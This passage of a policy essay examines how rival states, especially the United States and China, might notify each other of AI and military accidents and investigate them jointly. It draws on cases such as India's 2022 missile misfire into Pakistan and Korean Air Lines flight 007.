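The obvious objection to all these designs is that China does not answer in a crisis. It ignored the hotline in 1999 and 2001 and left the military link idle in 2022 and 2023. An AI accident that closed a Chinese hospital would cause the same anger as the Belgrade bombing, and China might again refuse to answer.

The record is less discouraging for notices than for conversations. In each of those cases, one side wanted to talk, and Beijing could show its displeasure by refusing. A written notice, like the written messages carried by the 1963 hotline, can arrive without anyone's consent. Chinese technicians can check its details without replying, and their superiors can still show anger in public.

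There is also evidence that low-level notices can outlast a political break. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, but said it would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. In September 2024, China notified the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. Both examples concern planned launches, which are easier to announce than an embarrassing accident. Still, they show that governments on bad terms will give routine notice of a launch when they don't want it misread.

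One reason China distrusts crisis lines is that its strategists have long suspected they make American patrols near its coast safer, and so encourage more of them. An agreement on uncrewed patrol boats would raise the same suspicion. An agreement on stray software agents should raise less, because China gains nothing from leaving an American company's agent loose in its networks, and its own developers could one day have to explain a similar accident. Elmgren and Koh see signs that worry about AI is growing on both sides, and mention concern in both capitals about Anthropic's Mythos model. These are reasons to begin with civilian incidents and address patrol boats later.

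None of this guarantees that anyone in Beijing or Washington would read a notice in time. The two governments could at least check the line in advance by exchanging test messages like those of 1963. If each duty desk had to acknowledge a short test several times a day, a missed acknowledgement would show within hours that the line was dead, and the other side could send urgent notices through an embassy until the line worked again.

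## Military AI accidents and joint investigation by rivals

An uncrewed boat that rams a rival's frigate could start a crisis faster than most software failures, because the frigate is armed and its officers already expect hostile moves. Most rules on reporting and investigating AI incidents do not apply to armed forces, so what happens after such an accident depends on how militaries investigate themselves and whether hostile governments can examine the same evidence.

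### Why incident rules leave armed forces out

The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act grew during drafting. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, excluded systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. A compromise text later that year, under Slovenia's presidency of the EU Council, added national security. The final *Article 2* excludes any system sold, put into service or used exclusively for "military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a company.

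The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* explains why the Act excludes military systems. The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of member states, and security agencies have their own operational needs and national rules. For lethal force and defence, the recital calls international law "the more appropriate legal framework". The treaty argument concerns who can make rules and does not show that military systems need fewer of them. The argument from international law is incomplete because that law limits what states may do with weapons but contains no general duty to tell another state that a weapon has malfunctioned.

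The exclusion depends on how people use a system, so the Act can cover one use of a product and exclude another. Suppose a port and a navy both use a commercial model to analyse shipping records, and it confuses two vessels. The Act would cover the port's use but not the navy's, although only the navy's mistake might send warplanes after the wrong ship. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* adds that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover.

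Other instruments have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence. Annex 13, the basis for investigating air crashes, covers only civil aircraft. Even rules written for armed forces may not cover uncrewed systems. The definition of "military vessel" in the 2014 memorandum between the United States and China on encounters at sea seems to exclude them, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, an account of a 2023 workshop at CNAS.

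The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents shows a way around such a gap. Its duty to notify covers reactors but not nuclear weapons, but the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China and the United States, have said they intend to report weapons accidents too. Governments could make the same kind of promise about military AI without reopening any treaty or law.

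### How an air force investigates itself

The US Air Force usually holds two inquiries after a serious aircraft accident. A safety board investigates first, looking only for ways to prevent a repeat. It can promise confidentiality to witnesses, including engineers from the company that built the equipment. Statements made under that promise, along with the board's analysis and recommendations, are *privileged*, which means the Air Force keeps them out of court cases, disciplinary action and the public record.

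The safety board then passes the factual evidence, such as maintenance records and flight data, to a separate accident board. This board interviews the witnesses again, without promising confidentiality, and writes a report that the Air Force can give to the families and the public. The American army and navy have similar pairs of inquiries.

A 1984 Supreme Court case shows what the privilege protects. A pilot who had been badly hurt while ejecting from his aircraft sued the makers of the ejection equipment. The companies asked for the confidential statements that he and the airman who looked after his parachute had given to the safety board. The court let the Air Force withhold the statements, though the companies could still get the facts of the accident.

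Much of this would suit military AI, since operators and contractors' engineers need the same protection as pilots to speak openly. The separation also means the armed force already has a report suitable for outsiders, and it could give a version of it to the state whose ship was hit.

But both boards belong to the armed force whose system failed. A rival that receives only the public report cannot know whether it matches the privileged one. For example, the safety board might conclude that commanders rushed the boat into service, while the public report mentions only a faulty sensor.

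### An exercise on military AI accidents

In 2025, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran a tabletop exercise at five regional meetings, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. State delegations and some participants from outside government played officials of a country in a worsening fictional conflict. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), by Yasmin Afina, describes the exercise.

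In the first half, the country had two months to buy three AI systems: equipment to disrupt enemy radio and radar, a swarm of uncrewed craft to track smuggling, and software to advise commanders, including on whether to use force. For each system, players voted for three of ten safeguards. These included regular legal reviews, access to the training data, and *digital forensics*, the tools and rules for reconstructing what a system did.

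Independent third-party review got few votes overall, though participants in the European and North American meeting were more open to it. Participants had only three choices, so a low vote did not mean they thought a safeguard worthless. But some worried about confidentiality and suggested vetting the reviewer, giving the job to a parliamentary body, or finding technical ways to protect secrets. Officials who hesitate to show a system to an auditor they chose will be much more reluctant to show it to a rival.

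The second half began after the country had used one of the systems. The system had at first worked as instructed but with an unintended side effect, and had then malfunctioned, causing further unintended consequences. Players had to hold an after-action review that covered both an accident without a technical fault and one with a fault.

Participants wanted to suspend the system at once and send in a forensic unit to retrace the decisions, find the source of the malfunction and check whether anyone had interfered. They also wanted someone to handle publicity, because footage might already be online and might involve other states. Contracts should specify in advance what a supplier owes after an accident, since a poorer country might otherwise have no legal means of pursuing a foreign company. Participants favoured talking to neighbours and allies, and reporting incidents internationally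 so that others could learn from them. They raised the possibility of a joint investigation but did not settle how to choose who should lead it.

To prevent repeats, they suggested zones around sensitive sites where a system would not operate, kill switches, and better screens. For example, a screen that shows a commander a "success rate" should make clear what counts as success.

These are sensible ideas, but the account of the second half gives only general themes and does not include how many people supported each. The European and North American meeting, the one the United States attended, ran out of time for the second half, so the exercise provides no evidence of how American officials would handle a military AI accident.

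### What the international texts ask for

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, is mostly about preventing failures. States that endorse it agree that their military AI should have safeguards, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. They also agree to document how they develop their systems, in a form that their own defence personnel can audit. The text does not mention investigating an accident or telling another state about one. Sixty countries have endorsed it, by Horowitz's count, but it is not legally binding.

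At the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a text that encouraged states to exchange lessons learned. The United States endorsed it, but China sent a delegation and declined to sign, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024).

The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced the most specific wording so far. REAIM (2026) invites states to keep audit trails, with mechanisms for reporting incidents and learning from them. It also suggests that they consider digital forensics and clear processes for "after-action reviews and investigations". These are all national measures. At the international level, it calls only for states to consider crisis-communication arrangements and to exchange lessons voluntarily, so a state could follow the whole document without showing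 a rival what went wrong in an accident.

The list of endorsers is a bigger weakness. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) names 45 countries, but not the United States, China, Russia or India. Pakistan, which has had reason to care how a neighbour investigates its own accidents, did endorse it.

### India's missile in Pakistan

At 18:43 Pakistani time on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air force detected a supersonic object over India. It crossed the border three minutes later, and less than four minutes after that it crashed near the town of Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* concludes that it was very probably a BrahMos, a cruise missile that India developed with Russia. The missile was unarmed, and nobody was hurt.

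Pakistani officials said India did not use the military hotline. Pakistan's air defence centre grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours, and reportedly kept frontline bases on high alert until 14 March. India admitted the launch on 11 March, a day after Pakistan announced the crash. Kimball (2022) notes in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* that a 2005 agreement requires each country to give three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. But the BrahMos is a cruise missile and this was not a planned test, so the agreement did not cover the launch.

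India's defence ministry first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Officials later spoke of human error, and in August the air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedure, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). The Federation of American Scientists points out that India had a financial reason to prefer the second explanation. In January it had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, and a defect in the weapon could have hurt further sales. This gave Pakistan a reason to doubt the finding, though it does not make the finding wrong.

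Pakistan had demanded a joint inquiry on 12 March. *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022), from Pakistan's Press Information Department, lists seven sets of questions, including why India had not warned Pakistan immediately, what route the missile had taken, whether India kept its missiles primed during maintenance, and whether its armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been in charge. India never accepted the demand. In August, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained in *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident* (2022) that India had "failed to respond" to the demand.

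India had good reason not to answer every question. The missile may have been following a wartime route already loaded into its guidance system, in which case a full account of its flight would have shown Pakistan part of an attack plan. But India could have explained why nobody called, and confirmed that its air force had been in charge of the missile throughout, without revealing anything useful about the weapon.

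More about the cause emerged after one of the dismissed officers sued. The air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile's combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box, and that the crew knew this but failed to stop the launcher's commander. The officer replied that he had been in no position to prevent the launch, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). India could have sent this short explanation to Islamabad in 2022, since it would be of little use to an enemy, rather than leaving Pakistani officials to learn it from news reports of the lawsuit.

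When opposing the officer's case in 2023, the Indian government's lawyer said that the launch could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

### Korean Air Lines flight 007

On 31 August 1983, a Korean airliner left Anchorage for Seoul with 269 people aboard and soon drifted north of its route. Over the next five hours it flew across Soviet territory twice. Soviet commanders mistook it for an RC-135, an American reconnaissance plane, and a fighter shot it down near the island of Sakhalin, killing everyone aboard.

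ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, investigated that year without the flight recorders and could only list hypotheses about why the crew had strayed. Soviet divers had recovered the recorders within two months, but the Soviet government kept them secret and maintained that the airliner had been spying. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release* describes documents, released after the Soviet Union collapsed, that showed this story was a cover-up.

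Russian President Boris Yeltsin handed over the evidence in stages. In October 1992 he released transcripts and other papers, and expressed regret that his country had not told the truth. *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data*, in The Moscow Times, reported South Korean officials' complaints that they had received a transcript of the last minutes but not the recorders. In November, Yeltsin brought a recorder case to Seoul as a "show of friendship and apology". In December, ICAO's council reopened the inquiry and asked for the original tapes.

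For the reopened inquiry, Russia signed an agreement to hand over the "original and unaltered" tapes. French experts read them in Paris under ICAO's authority, with rules on confidentiality and safekeeping, and representatives of Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States came to the laboratory. Each of the four states had part of the evidence. Russia also supplied recordings of its fighter pilots and command centres, the United States supplied the air traffic tapes from Anchorage, and Japan supplied those from Tokyo. The investigators checked the recordings against one another and found no contradictions.

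ICAO (1993) found that the autopilot had held one compass heading almost from take-off. The crew had either left it in the wrong mode or switched it to the navigation computer when the aircraft was already too far off track for the computer to take over. They did not know that they were off course or that a fighter was behind them. The fighter's pilot had flashed his lights and fired his cannon to attract their attention, but the investigators could not establish how far away he was at the time.

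In June 1993 ICAO's council thanked all the states for their full cooperation and made the report on Flight 007 public. The states still disagreed about responsibility. According to *More Facts on Flight 007*, an opinionated article in The Christian Science Monitor, a Russian report stressed the crew's navigation error and said the fighter had attacked only after proper attempts at contact. The article calls this account a gross misrepresentation. A joint inquiry can establish technical facts, such as which mode an autopilot was in, without resolving a dispute between governments over blame.

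Flight 007 shows that former enemies can investigate together, but they did so only ten years after the shootdown, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. It was easier for Yeltsin to expose the lies of a government he had helped to bring down than it would have been for an Indian minister in 2022 to expose his own air force.

### The argument for joint post-mortems

Proposals for review between rivals, such as the one in Godek and Elmgren's dialogue, rely on an argument with four premises:

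1. Both sides lose from an accidental conflict.
2. Once people know what caused an accident, they can prevent a repeat.
3. A state can share the cause without revealing its capabilities.
4. The other side will believe the findings.

If all four are true, two rivals should investigate their accidents together.

The premise about losses is the safest. Horowitz bases his case for confidence-building measures on rivals' shared interest in avoiding war, and India's lawyer said much the same in court. But states can share that interest without having enough reason to investigate jointly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a repeat of an accident would have a 1% chance of starting a conflict that costs the state responsible $100 billion. That state's own inquiry would cut the chance to 0.5%, and admitting the rival's investigators would cut it further, to 0.4%. Admitting them is then worth 0.1%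 of $100 billion, or $100 million, which is less than India's export contract. A government that thought a joint inquiry might lose it such a contract would investigate alone.

The state that owns a weapon can prevent most repeats of an accident on its own. Knowing the cause doesn't guarantee prevention, since the US Army had a written warning about the Patriot missile system's automatic mode more than ten years before the shootdowns of 2003. Rivals also seldom use the same weapons, so one side may learn little from a fault in the other's software.

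Joint investigation adds most when two systems have reacted to each other. For example, an uncrewed boat might meet a frigate head-on and turn right, as the collision rules require, while the frigate's captain, unsure whether anyone is steering the boat, turns left to avoid it, and the two collide. Each vessel's records would show the other swerving into its path, and only someone with both sets could see that each was trying to avoid the other. Flight 007 was a case of this kind, because the flight recorders showed what the crew did and the Soviet command tapes showed what the commanders believed.

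Whether a cause can be shared safely depends on the cause.

| Cause | What the owner could tell a rival | What it would hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The craft lost contact with its operators | When contact ended, and that the craft will now stop when this happens | Radio frequencies and range |
| The crew skipped a safety step | Which step, and the new check on it | How quickly the weapon can be ready to fire |
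| Somebody entered the wrong coordinates | At what stage the error crept in | Other stored routes and targets |
| The software mistook one object for another | That it made such a mistake, and what limits now apply to its use | The images or signals that cause the mistake |

The premise holds fairly well for the first three rows but poorly for the last, because a rival could use an explanation of that failure to fool the software again. Unfortunately, that kind of failure is also the most specific to AI.

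Horowitz adds that disclosure might help a rival make its own AI more reliable and therefore more effective. Greater reliability would partly help prevent accidents, since a rival's boat would be less likely to cause a collision. He thinks the easiest things to share would resemble permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because these improve safety without improving the weapon. He says it is unclear how that would work for AI.

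Owners can redact a log to protect secrets, but they can just as easily redact embarrassing facts. It would help a little if, on the day of the accident, the owner gave its rival a *cryptographic hash* of the log, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The hash reveals nothing about the contents. If the owner later showed the log to someone both sides trusted, that person could use the hash to confirm that nobody had edited it since that day. The owner could still have falsified the log before computing the hash.

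The premise about belief matters most, because a state that wanted only to fix its own boat would not need to investigate with its rival. It is also the weakest premise, because outsiders cannot see how much autonomy a craft has. A navy could say that its boat was steering itself when an officer was steering it.

A rival is most likely to believe findings it can check against its own records. The frigate's radar can confirm the boat's track to the second, and its receivers may show whether the boat was sending or receiving signals. The rival has no such records for checking findings about what happened inside the model.

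A neutral third party could examine evidence that the rival is not allowed to see. ICAO was able to do this for flight 007 because the victim was a civil airliner and France had a laboratory that everyone accepted. Military AI has no equivalent of ICAO. Participants in UNIDIR's exercise mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency for accidents with a nuclear aspect, but that would exclude most accidents involving uncrewed boats. Two rivals would have to agree on a country or laboratory before an accident, because afterwards each would suspect the other's choice.

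Unilateral publication needs nobody's consent and can start within a day. If India had called Islamabad on the evening of 9 March and sent the sentence about the connectors a few weeks later, Pakistan would have had fewer complaints. The drawback is that the owner decides what to publish. Even so, a government that states specific facts risks having to correct them if they are false, as India had to do after announcing a malfunction.

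For rivals such as the United States and China, the most realistic arrangement would be to hold separate inquiries and share limited data. Each side would investigate its own people and software in private, as the US Air Force does. The two sides would then give their tracks, signals and timings for the minutes in which their craft met to a laboratory they both accept, which would publish a single timeline without assigning blame. They could try this first on a near miss in which nobody was hurt, since neither government would have to answer for deaths.
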